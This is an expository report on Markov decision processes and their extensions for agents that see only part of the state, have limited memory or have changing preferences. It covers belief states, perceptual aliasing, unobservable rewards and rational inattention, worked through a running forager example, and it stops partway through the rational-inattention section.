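# Sequential decision models for agents with limited perception and changing preferences

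## What a standard Markov decision process assumes about the agent

In a sequential decision problem, someone makes repeated choices, and each choice affects later situations. Restocking a warehouse, treating a chronic illness and playing backgammon are examples. The standard mathematical model of these problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which dates to the mathematician Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s and is used in operations research, control engineering and artificial intelligence. In an MDP, the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next situation and the reward.

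A standard Markov decision process assumes two things about the agent, which is the person, animal or program making the choices. The agent sees the state of its world, and a single unchanging reward function determines what counts as good. Many real agents meet neither condition. A doctor sees symptoms and test results rather than the disease itself, and a patient who puts a long life first at fifty may put comfort first at eighty.

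### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the model in its usual form, with a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that once the current state is known, earlier history doesn't help predict the future. The standard model is also stationary, which means that P and r don't change over time.

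A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes, or with what probabilities, given what it has to go on. A deterministic policy picks one definite action in each state. A stationary policy picks in the same way whatever the date. The value of a policy π from a starting state s is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

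The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the sum of rewards finite when the process never ends. If no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, mention two reasons for discounting besides convenience. An agent may be able to invest an early reward. Also, if a process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step, as when a robot may break down, its expected total reward is the same as the expected discounted total of a process that runs forever.

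The rest of this report uses the example of a forager that picks the left or right patch each day. One patch holds berries and the other holds nuts. The forager earns 1 if it comes home with the food it currently prefers and 0 otherwise. The state is the layout, either berries-left or berries-right. Suppose the forager sees the layout, the layout never changes, and the forager always prefers berries. Then it goes to the berries every day and earns a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

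Nobody needs a theory for that. In larger problems today's best action may pay badly now and well later, and the standard tool for weighing the two is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \right\}$$

The value of a state under the best possible behaviour is the largest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. For the forager, this equation reduces to V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. The general equation also has exactly one solution, because applying its right-hand side to any two guesses about the values shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Value iteration finds the solution by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. From a guess of zero, the forager's value rises to 1, 1.9 and then 2.71, and after 44 rounds it is within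 0.1 of the answer. Once the values are known, the agent only needs to take an action that attains the maximum in each state.

### Why one fixed rule is enough

When the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1, some deterministic, stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. This policy can be written as a table with one action per state. It does as well as any policy that chooses actions at random, and Belomestny and colleagues add that policies with access to the whole history do no better.

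In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), the agent gains nothing by choosing actions at random, because the average value of several actions never exceeds the value of the best one. It also gains nothing by remembering the past, because it sees the current state, and by the Markov property that state already contains everything the past could add to a forecast. If the agent cannot see the state, memory can help, since old observations may be the only clue to which state it is in. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) write in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that an MDP implies full and perfect perception, meaning that the agent perceives the actual state.

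The best action in a given state does not depend on the date. Ronald Howard proved this in 1960, and Boutilier and colleagues explain why it holds. However long the process has run, an infinite number of steps still lies ahead, so an agent that returns to a state faces the same future as last time and the same action is still best.

Their example of an office robot shows why "exactly the future" matters. The robot can fetch and deliver mail, which always works, or coffee, which earns more but reaches the user on only 30% of attempts. With two steps left before the process ends, the robot should fetch the mail. With three steps left, it should fetch the coffee, since it then has two tries at delivery, and the expected values are 2.43 for coffee and 2.0 for mail. The best action changes even though the office is the same in both cases, because the number of steps left is different. A reward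 function that changes with time causes the same problem as a deadline, since the agent can return to a familiar state and face a different future.

### When learning can stop

In reinforcement learning, the agent does not initially know the transition probabilities and has to learn by acting. If it is looking for a fixed table, the search can end. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field should drop several habits of thought, including designing agents that find a solution and then stop learning. It traces this habit to the MDP, in which an optimal policy always exists. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that the model and the aim reinforce each other. Researchers who want a finished policy will want a model in which one exists, and test environments that reset so that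 the agent can practise. The paper also argues that switching to a model with hidden states would not be enough to solve the problem, because researchers tend to keep the same assumptions about the environment.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that most systems should keep learning after release. They concede that stopping is sensible for a checkers program that has provably solved the game, because more learning could not raise its win rate. They object to stopping when the world or the goals change, as with a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users like. They therefore accept the theorem but disagree about how many real problems resemble checkers.

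### Breaking each assumption once

Suppose now that the forager can't see the layout and learns what a patch holds only by going there. Berries-left and berries-right are equally likely, and the layout never changes. Without memory, the forager's best option is some fixed chance of going left each day. "Always left" yields 10 in one layout and 0 in the other, while a daily coin toss yields an expected 5 in both. Every such rule averages 5 across the two layouts, and none is best in both. This illustrates a general fact from *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) that when the state is partly hidden, there may be no single stationary policy that is best from every state. A forager with memory guesses on the first day, for an expected 0.5, and knows where the berries are from then on. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, so memory, which added nothing when the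 layout was visible, now nearly doubles the total.

In the next case, the forager can see the layout again, but its taste changes. Berries are on the left, and the forager wants berries one day and nuts the next, alternating forever. Going left earns 1 on berry days and 0 on nut days, even though the state of the patches is the same, so there is no single function r(s, a) to put into the Bellman equation. A forager that goes left every day, starting on a berry day, earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26, while one that follows its taste earns 10. If the taste instead changed once, permanently, after the forager had learned to go left and stopped learning, the forager would earn nothing from then on.

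Enlarging the state is an obvious repair in both cases. In the hidden world, the state can include what the forager has found so far. In the changeable world, it can include today's taste, or just whether the day is odd or even. The forager can see all of these. Each enlarged problem is again an MDP and again has an optimal fixed table.

### Powell's claim about the state

Warren Powell, an operations researcher at Princeton, holds that this always works and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. People who use MDPs have been surprisingly loose about defining a state. On the web page *State variables*, Powell recalls asking the probabilist Erhan Çinlar for a definition, and Çinlar replied, "that which cannot be defined." In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell (2020) defines a state variable as a function of the history that, together with any new information from outside,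 is necessary and sufficient to compute the rewards or costs, the constraints on action and the transition to the next state. He concludes, "All properly modeled systems are Markovian."

Çinlar wrote in a textbook that every random process can be made Markovian by enlarging the state enough. Powell objects to the word "made", arguing that a list of variables that leaves out something the model needs was never the state. Boutilier and colleagues similarly attribute the Markov property to a model rather than to the system it describes. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the limiting case, in which the state is the complete past and every random process is Markov. It also handles dynamics that vary with time by adding a clock, and hidden states by replacing the state with a belief state, the agent's probabilities over what the hidden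 state might be. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) handles preferences that depend on the past by adding a "preference memory" to the physical state.

No example could refute Powell's claim, since any counterexample would count as badly modelled. The claim works better as an instruction to the modeller to keep adding information until nothing relevant is missing. Powell says nobody can be sure of having followed it, and gives the example of a health agency fighting flu. The true share of infected people depends on the share 24 periods earlier, on recent cold weather and on vaccinations. The agency sees only noisy case counts, and fits a model to the last three counts and the latest vaccinations. This model is Markovian in its own variables. Whoever wrote the simulation can see that the model leaves out relevant history, but the agency cannot. Powell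 therefore also claims that all models of real problems are possibly non-Markovian, which only appears to contradict the first claim. This is a problem for an agent with limited perception, because it cannot see everything the instruction tells it to include.

Even when a modeller knows what to add to the state, adding it makes the state larger. In Powell's recurring example, the owner of a battery buys and sells power, and the state starts as two numbers, the charge and the current price. If tomorrow's price depends on the last three prices, the state grows to four numbers. If the owner must also estimate how strongly it depends on each of them, the running estimates bring the total to 16. Including the current supply of wind power and forecasts of it for the next 24 periods brings the total to 41.

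The number of possible states grows much faster than the number of variables. Each yes-or-no variable doubles it, so twenty of them give about a million states, and one round of value iteration may have to consider every pair of states for every action. *Sufficient Markov Decision Processes with Alternating Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that almost any decision process becomes an MDP if one concatenates enough past data, but that the result can be very hard to model. Powell is less worried, arguing that a large number of states rules out only methods that keep a separate entry for each state, and that other kinds of policy don't need one. That is true, but such methods generally give up the guarantee of finding the optimal policy, which was much of the model's appeal.

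Treating the whole history as the state satisfies the Markov property, but it also makes learning harder. An agent learns what an action does in a state by being in that state more than once. A state that contains the complete past never recurs, so the agent gets only one example of each state. Bowling and Elelimy illustrate this by pointing out that their readers can never return to the state they were in before reading the sentence that makes this point.

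The forager with the alternating taste raises a different difficulty. Its total of 10 counts berries eaten on berry days and nuts eaten on nut days equally, because whoever wrote the enlarged reward function chose to count them that way. Adding the taste to the state did not settle whether that choice was right, or whether a forager that wants berries today should care about getting nuts tomorrow. Even if a larger state can always make the standard model work on paper, we still need to ask how much computation and experience it requires, and which questions it leaves for someone else to answer.

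## Acting when the state is only partly observed

A forager that can't see the layout of its patches can treat everything it has found so far as part of its state. That list grows every day, and most of it soon stops mattering. The standard remedy is to replace the list with a probability for each state the world might be in. The resulting model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which the control theorist Karl Johan Åström described in general form in 1965. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected the operations research on POMDPs with artificial intelligence. Its example is a robot that has a map of an office building but can lose track of its position, because its wheels slip and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner.

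A POMDP has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as an ordinary MDP. It adds a set of observations and a function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent receives o but never sees s′.

### The belief state

The agent's belief state b assigns a probability b(s) to every state the world might be in. After taking action a and observing o, the agent computes a new belief:

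$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, given the old belief. The factor O then raises the probability of states in which this observation was likely. The denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot that tries to go east moves east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and stays put if a wall blocks it. It starts out equally likely to be on any of the three identical squares. After it tries once to go east and doesn't see the goal, it assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to being on the first, second and fourth squares. After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, the probabilities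 are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot has seen only identical squares, but it is now fairly sure that it is on the fourth, because from the second it would probably have stepped onto the goal.

The forager can do the same. Suppose it always wants berries, and the two patches sometimes swap contents overnight. It learns each day's layout by eating. The next morning it gets a cue, perhaps a smell on the wind, that indicates the true layout 80% of the time.

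If the patches swap with probability 0.1, the forager starts the day with a belief of 0.9 in the old layout. Suppose the cue then points to the new layout. The probability that the layout is old and the cue wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that the layout is new and the cue right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The belief in the old layout therefore falls to 0.18/0.26, or 0.69, and the forager still goes where the berries were yesterday, as it would have without the cue. It finds berries on 90% of days either way, so the cue doesn't improve its foraging.

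If the patches swap with probability 0.3, a contrary cue lowers the belief to 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37. The forager now follows the cue, which raises its success rate from 0.7 to 0.8. The cue's accuracy hasn't changed, but the forager's own forecast is now less accurate than the cue, as it is whenever the chance of a swap lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

The difference is visible on a graph of the forager's best chance of success today against its belief b in berries-left. This chance is the larger of b and 1 − b, so the graph is a V with a height of 1 at each end and 0.5 in the middle. When swaps are rare, an agreeing cue and a contrary cue lead to beliefs of 0.97 and 0.69 in the old layout. Both lie on the same arm of the V, so their average height is the same as the height without a cue. When swaps are more common, the two beliefs are 0.90 and 0.37, which lie on opposite arms, so their average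 height is greater than the height without a cue. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best value over any fixed number of steps is always convex and made of straight pieces, though its lowest point need not be in the middle, since one state may be worse than the other. Convexity means that the value at an average of two beliefs is never higher than the average of their two values, so free information can't hurt an agent that uses it correctly. If getting the information reduces the agent's reward, the agent should get it only when the gain is larger than the reduction. The second forager should therefore give up less than 0.1 in reward a day for its cue.

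The forager learns the layout whichever patch it visits, so it never has to choose between eating and learning. The office robot, however, may have to stop to read a sign, which delays it. A POMDP has no separate category for actions that gather information. Its optimal policy takes into account the information each action provides, along with its reward and its effect on the state.

### What the belief state costs

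Once the agent has the correct belief, knowing more about its past would not improve its forecasts. Beliefs therefore evolve as a Markov process, and the agent faces an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action is its expected reward under the belief, Σ b(s) r(s, a). An optimal policy for this "belief MDP" is also optimal for the original problem.

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the reward may look strange because the agent seems to earn it merely by believing it is in a good state. They answer that the beliefs are the true probabilities, because the agent computes them from a correct model of the world. Without a correct model, the objection stands. If the patches swap with probability 0.3 but the forager's model uses 0.1, the forager ignores the cue. It expects to find berries on 90% of days and finds them on 70%, though it could have found them on 80%. A poor record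 could reveal the error, but the forager can apply the update formula correctly every morning and still not fix the model, because the formula has no step for doing so. The modeller would have to make the swap probability another hidden part of the state, which enlarges the problem again.

The second difficulty is that beliefs form a continuum. The probability the forager assigns to one of its two layouts can be any number between 0 and 1, so no table can list an action for every belief. For a fixed number of steps, the agent can instead choose among policy trees. A policy tree specifies a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. With two actions and two observations, there are 8 trees of two steps, 128 of three steps, 32,768 of four and more than two billion of five. Usually, most of these trees are not the best choice for any belief, so a planner can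 discard them. The "witness" algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues searches for a belief at which a new tree would do better than any in its current collection, and adds a tree only when it finds such a belief.

Some problems remain hard no matter how well the planner prunes. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) compared ordinary MDPs with partly observed ones. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When the state is only partly observed and the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Computer scientists generally expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems.

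With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy earns more than a given amount, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. This holds with or without discounting, but it matters much less with discounting because a planner can still approximate the best value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the 44th step adds less than 0.1 to the total, so a planner that looks 44 steps ahead can get within 0.1 of the best value. Without discounting, later rewards don't fade, and Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximate versions of the problem.

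Looking 44 steps ahead solves the problem only in principle, because with two actions and two observations the number of policy trees is 2 raised to a power of about 17.6 trillion. That is the worst case, though. The forager's problem is trivial because every meal makes it certain of the state again.

### When different states look the same

An agent can avoid these difficulties by skipping beliefs and responding only to its latest observation. Such a policy is called memoryless. In the office building, a robot with a memoryless policy would do the same thing at all junctions that look alike. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) uses "perceptual aliasing" for situations that currently look the same but require different responses. For example, a robot that can only see forward can't tell whether there is a battery charger behind it, and so can't tell whether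 it should back up.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes an example in which a memoryless agent should act at random. The world has two states that look identical, and two actions, A and B. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R is A in the first state and B in the second.

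An agent that can see the state earns R at every step by alternating between A and B. A memoryless agent that always chooses A earns R at most once, then stays in the second state and loses R at every step. Always choosing B has the same result in the other state. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step gains and loses R equally often. The totals for R = 1 and γ = 0.9 are as follows.

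| Policy | Discounted total | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Best action for the true state | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternate A and B without seeing the state, worst start | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always the same action, best start | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The argument that randomising can't help in an ordinary MDP applies to one state at a time. Here, the agent must use the same rule in both states, and its action also determines the next state. The coin toss is better because it lets the agent leave a state in which a fixed action would trap it. No deterministic stationary policy is optimal among the memoryless policies, and the loss from using one can be made arbitrarily large by increasing R.

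Tossing a coin is still far worse than seeing the state, and also worse than alternating actions blindly, which picks the wrong action at most once. But an agent that alternates has to remember its last action or keep track of time. Singh and colleagues exclude such policies because an agent with memory could use it to estimate the state instead. They concede that their only reason for restricting the search to stationary policies is to save computation.

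The best memoryless policy may depend on where the agent starts, as it did for the forager that had no memory. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend ranking policies by average reward per step, which doesn't depend on the starting point if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Michael Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, which again makes a polynomial-time algorithm unlikely. The same paper notes that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice, though standard learning methods are not always good at finding them.

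### Learning where to look

Aliasing, where different states look alike to the agent, can ruin learning even when those states call for the same action. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) showed this in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After every step, the agent adjusts its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value estimate of the next state.

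In one example, an agent moves along a row of seven states, numbered 0 to 6, followed by a goal worth 5,000. The discount factor is 0.8, and the best policy is to go right everywhere. The agent can't tell state 2 from state 5. Going right is correct in both, so the confusion wouldn't affect an agent that followed the best policy without learning, but it does affect one that is learning. The true values of states 2 and 5 are 2,048 and 4,000, and the agent gives both a single estimate somewhere in between. State 4 comes one step before state 5, so its estimate settles at about 0.8 times the shared one. From state 3, going back to state 2 therefore looks better than going forward to state 4, and even an agent that starts with the best policy learns to abandon it. Once the agent rarely reaches state 5, the shared estimate falls and going forward looks good again, so the agent keeps switching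 between policies.

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to let the agent choose where to look. Their simulated robot handles piles of coloured blocks and earns a reward when it picks up a green one. It can see details of only two objects at a time, which it selects by moving two markers. This makes learning circular, because the robot must look at the right blocks to learn the task but can't identify them without already knowing something about the task.

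Before each physical action, the robot shifts its attention four times and collects several descriptions of the same scene. It relies on the description with the highest estimated reward. If the outcome falls short of that estimate, it resets the estimate to zero. When chance plays no part in outcomes, a description that lumps together scenes of different value will eventually overestimate the reward, while an adequate description eventually stops doing so. The robot therefore comes to rely on the adequate ones. This wouldn't work if chance affected outcomes, because bad luck would also make the robot reset its estimates for good descriptions. The method has no memory, so some single view of each scene must contain everything the robot needs.

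Andrew McCallum removed both restrictions. *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) let an agent split one internal state into two only when the split helped it predict future reward. A later algorithm, U-Tree, applies the same test to what the agent sees now and to what it saw or did a few steps ago. U-Tree starts with one internal state that covers every situation, and splits a state when a statistical test shows that the situations on each side of the split lead to different rewards.

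In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum (1996) tested U-Tree on a simulated drive through highway traffic. The agent controls its steering and gaze but not its speed. At each step, it loses 10 points for scraping a slower truck, loses 1 point if a faster truck honks behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1. The simulation has over 21,000 world states and 2,500 possible sensor readings. The agent sometimes needs to remember three steps, but a state that always contained three full readings would have more than 15 billion possible values. U-Tree used 143 internal states and drove better than a policy that an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

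This is strong evidence that a useful enlargement of the state can be much smaller than a complete one. But U-Tree uses reward to choose its distinctions, so its 143 states suit one reward function. If reward depended on the colour of the trucks instead of on scraping them, the agent would need different distinctions. *Learning in Worlds with Objects* (Kaelbling, Oates and colleagues, 2001) describes the general trade-off. A model of how the world works can serve many tasks, but an agent can't represent all of a complex world. A policy learned for one task is quick to use but hard to transfer to another.

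### Rewards the agent cannot see

U-Tree also requires the reward to be observable. The definition of a POMDP doesn't guarantee this, because the reward depends on the hidden state and the observations may carry no information about the reward. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. Alice cares whether the donation saves someone but will probably never see the result.

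Some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. Suppose the forager can't tell berries from nuts by sight, taste or effect, and the layout never changes. It should always go left in one possible layout and always go right in the other, but nothing it observes will reveal which layout it is in. If both are equally likely, it can expect a reward of 0.5 a day whatever it does, while a forager that knew the layout would get 1. The difference is called regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated alternative, and here it never shrinks.

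A modeller could replace the unseen reward with its expected value given what the agent has observed. Kosoy shows that this leaves every policy's expected total reward unchanged but can change the regret. For the forager, the expected reward is 0.5 for either patch, so even the informed comparison agent seems to earn only 0.5, and the regret appears to be zero even though the forager does no better than before.

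Kosoy's solution is to allow only rewards that depend on differences some experiment could detect. For every such reward function, the agent has a procedure that eventually ends and gives an estimate, correct on average, of the reward when the procedure began. The experiment may do damage. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to check its work, but opening the shutter makes the machinery ruin the paperclips. The agent has to leave the box closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier checks.

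An agent may see the full state and still not know the reward. Another of Kosoy's examples is a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret for problems where the state is fully visible but the reward is not, provided that the experiments don't take too long on average and the agent can't make irreversible mistakes.

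The restriction to detectable differences excludes some reasonable goals. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its own body, and whether the sacrifice was worthwhile depends on what happens afterwards. If the robot would observe the same thing after its destruction no matter what happened, this kind of reward function must give the same value whether or not the person survives. Kosoy can allow rewards that no experiment could detect, but then loses the guarantee that the agent can learn.

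Parisi and colleagues proposed a related model in 2024, the monitored MDP. It adds a second process, the monitor, which controls whether the agent sees its reward. At each step the agent receives either a number or a symbol meaning "unobservable". The monitor can have its own states, actions and penalties. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) formally describes an ordinary MDP as the special case in which the monitor has one state and one action, imposes no penalties and always shows the true reward.

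*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers agents that may see their reward only in places with the right instruments, or only while carrying a particular item. Such an agent may need to plan several steps just to find out how well it is doing. The paper argues that earlier models, in which an agent can see its reward at any time by accepting a penalty, are too simple for many real cases.

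Optimism, a common exploration strategy, can fail when an agent cannot always observe its rewards. An optimistic agent assumes that anything untested is as good as possible, and it normally corrects this estimate when it tries an option and observes a lower reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a world with a small coin, a large coin and a button, in which the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing the button. An optimistic agent assigns both coins the same high value and takes the small one because it is closer. Since it sees no reward, it never lowers its estimate or learns that the large coin is better. To learn this, it has to press the button first, even though doing so would waste time if it already knew the values.

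If the monitor never shows any reward, the problem is what *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* calls "hopeless". If it sometimes does, the agent can model the reward from what it has seen and use the model's estimates when the reward is hidden. Parisi and colleagues stored these estimates in a table with separate entries. The later paper replaces the table with a learned function, so the agent can use similar cases to estimate rewards it has never observed. A forager could judge an unfamiliar berry by its colour in this way, and it would do well as long as colour remained a good guide to what it wanted.

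## Limits on memory and on information taken in

A forager can miss berries because a hill hides the patches, because it has forgotten where it saw them yesterday, or because it is too busy watching for hawks to look properly at patches in plain view. A better sensor would help only in the first case. In the other two, the information was available, but the forager failed to keep it or use it.

The belief state compensates only for poor sensors. It assumes the agent can store a probability for every state of the world, of which there may be millions, and update them all exactly after each observation. An agent that can't do this has to act on a smaller representation.

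### Acting on a limited summary

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, assume almost nothing about the world. The probability of the next observation may depend on the entire history of actions and observations, and there need not be a manageable set of hidden states behind it. Their agent, by contrast, has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed amount of computation per step. All it retains of its history is an agent state X, which it updates by a rule of the form

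$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, A_t, O_{t+1}, U_{t+1})$$

Here A is the action just taken, O is the new observation and U stands for any random numbers the agent uses. Belief states also follow a rule of this form, but their f must follow from the laws of probability. A designer of agent states can choose any f, including one that discards important information.

The agent state has to hold a description of the agent's present situation and what the agent has learned about the world. Dong and colleagues analyse an agent whose designer supplies a short list of possible situations and a fixed rule for moving between them. The learned part is a table with a value estimate and a count of past attempts for each action in each situation.

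The agent fills in the table by Q-learning, with two additions. First, its estimates are optimistic: they start at the highest possible value, and each update includes a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that action more often in that situation. Second, its planning horizon grows to roughly t^(1/5) steps after t steps of experience, so after 100,000 steps it plans about 10 steps ahead. Each time the horizon lengthens, the agent in effect forgets what it learned before. Dong and colleagues say they included this only to make the proof easier.

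They then compare the agent with the best policy of any kind, including policies that use the whole history. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average regret per step after T steps satisfies

$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}(T)}{T} \le \frac{120\sqrt{SA\log(2T^2)} + 5\tau}{T^{1/5}} + 4\Delta + \text{terms that vanish faster}$$

S is the number of situations on the agent's list, and A is the number of actions. The averaging time τ measures how long the best policy based on those situations takes to reach its long-run average reward. The bound does not depend on the number of states of the world, so it holds even if that number is infinite.

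The fraction shrinks as the agent learns, but the 4Δ term does not. Δ is the distortion, which measures how much the agent state obscures differences between histories. It is the largest difference in the value of the same action after two histories that produce the same agent state, over planning horizons of τ or longer.

If the agent state of the forager whose patches swap overnight with probability 0.3 records only where the berries were yesterday and leaves out the morning cue, the forager succeeds 70% of the time instead of 80%. More practice can't recover the lost 0.1 a day, because the forager can't tell whether the cue agrees with yesterday's location. Yesterday's patch holds berries with probability 0.90 when the cue agrees and 0.37 when it doesn't, so the distortion is 0.53.

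Four times 0.53 is more than 2, which is useless as a limit on losses when a day's reward can't exceed 1. The guarantee is informative only if the distortion is small. Still, Dong and colleagues show that in some worlds no policy based on the agent's situations can avoid losing at least Δ per step. Certain older methods could lose Δ times the averaging time, which may be enormous.

One example is a service station that handles one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs the station 50 cents and always finishes in one step, while slow service costs nothing and has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. New customers stay away if any of the last dozen had to wait. The agent's situation includes only whether a customer is present, so the agent cannot see the station's reputation.

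Always serving fast earns 50 cents a step, while always serving slowly earns about 9 cents. An agent that measures the arrival rate and assumes it will stay the same never finds a reason to pay for speed. An agent that experiments by serving an occasional customer fast doesn't find one either, because one slow service in the last dozen is enough to spoil the reputation. The optimistic learner eventually discovers that speed brings customers, but it doesn't represent why.

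That simulation used smoother schedules for the horizon and the bonus than those in the proof. With the proof's schedules, the agent took a very long time to improve. Dong and colleagues concede that bounds like theirs are very weak and rarely predict actual performance. With two situations and two actions, the fraction in the bound stays above 1 for more than 10^16 steps. The theorem is better evidence about what limits a small agent in the long run than about how fast it will learn. If the "big world hypothesis" is right and the world is always much larger than the agent, some distortion will always remain.

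### Which differences are worth remembering

Distortion can also be large when forgetting does no harm, because it measures differences in value even if they don't change the best action. When the patches swap with probability 0.1, the forager loses nothing by ignoring the cue. But its chance of finding berries in yesterday's patch is still either 0.97 or 0.69, depending on the cue, so the distortion is 0.28.

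*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem. Two histories can share a memory state at a loss of at most ε if one action is within ε of the best for both. When swaps are rare, yesterday's patch is the best choice whether or not the cue contradicts it, so the forager can merge the two kinds of morning without loss. When the swap probability is 0.3, going back after a contrary cue succeeds with probability 0.37, while switching patches succeeds with probability 0.63. Merging then loses 0.26 on the 38% of mornings with a contrary cue, which accounts for the missing 0.1 a day.

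Checking histories in pairs is not enough. If patches A and B are good choices after one history, B and C after another, and A and C after a third, then any two of these histories have a good choice in common but all three do not. The paper proves that finding the best way to divide histories among a fixed number of memory states is NP-hard. Its learning method, DeMem, therefore starts with shared memory states and splits one only when the data show that the histories in it need different actions. The regret again includes a part that grows in proportion to time, because learning cannot make up for having too few memory states.

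DeMem is intended for agents built on language models that must answer questions about long conversations with limited room for earlier text. Such systems usually retrieve passages that resemble the question. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, retrieval by description found 66% of the relevant evidence, and DeMem found 83% with the same budget. The theory behind DeMem is narrower than that of Dong and colleagues in one respect, since it treats each question as an independent draw that the agent's earlier answers don't influence. This assumption fits the forager example, because the forager's visits don't move the berries, but it doesn't fit the service station example.

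### Putting a price on information

A memory with a fixed number of states imposes a hard limit, while another approach lets the agent take in as much information as it likes but penalizes it for the amount. The economist Christopher Sims developed this idea under the name rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of limited capacity. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention* that the theory assumes information is freely available and people choose what to attend to and how closely. For example, someone checking a bank balance might look for a minus sign and read the digits carefully only if there is one.

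The usual measure of the amount taken in comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, define mutual information as the uncertainty about one variable that disappears once another is known. For a state s with probability μ(s) and a policy π, it is

$$I(S;A) = \sum_{s}\mu(s)\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}, \qquad p(a) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

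The average frequency p(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states. If the agent behaves the same way in every state, then π(a | s) equals p(a), the logarithm is zero and the agent has used no information. The formula refers to actions and omits the agent's internal signals because an agent penalized for using information would never distinguish two signals that lead to the same action.

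Suppose the forager's two layouts are equally likely, so it starts with one bit of uncertainty. If it picks the berry patch with probability q in either layout, each choice uses 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits of information about the layout. A forager limited to half a bit per choice can therefore pick the berry patch at most about 89% of the time. The first half bit raises its success rate by about 39 percentage points, and the second by only about 11.

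Instead of imposing a limit, one can subtract a price λ per unit of information from the expected reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] - \lambda\, I(S;A)$$

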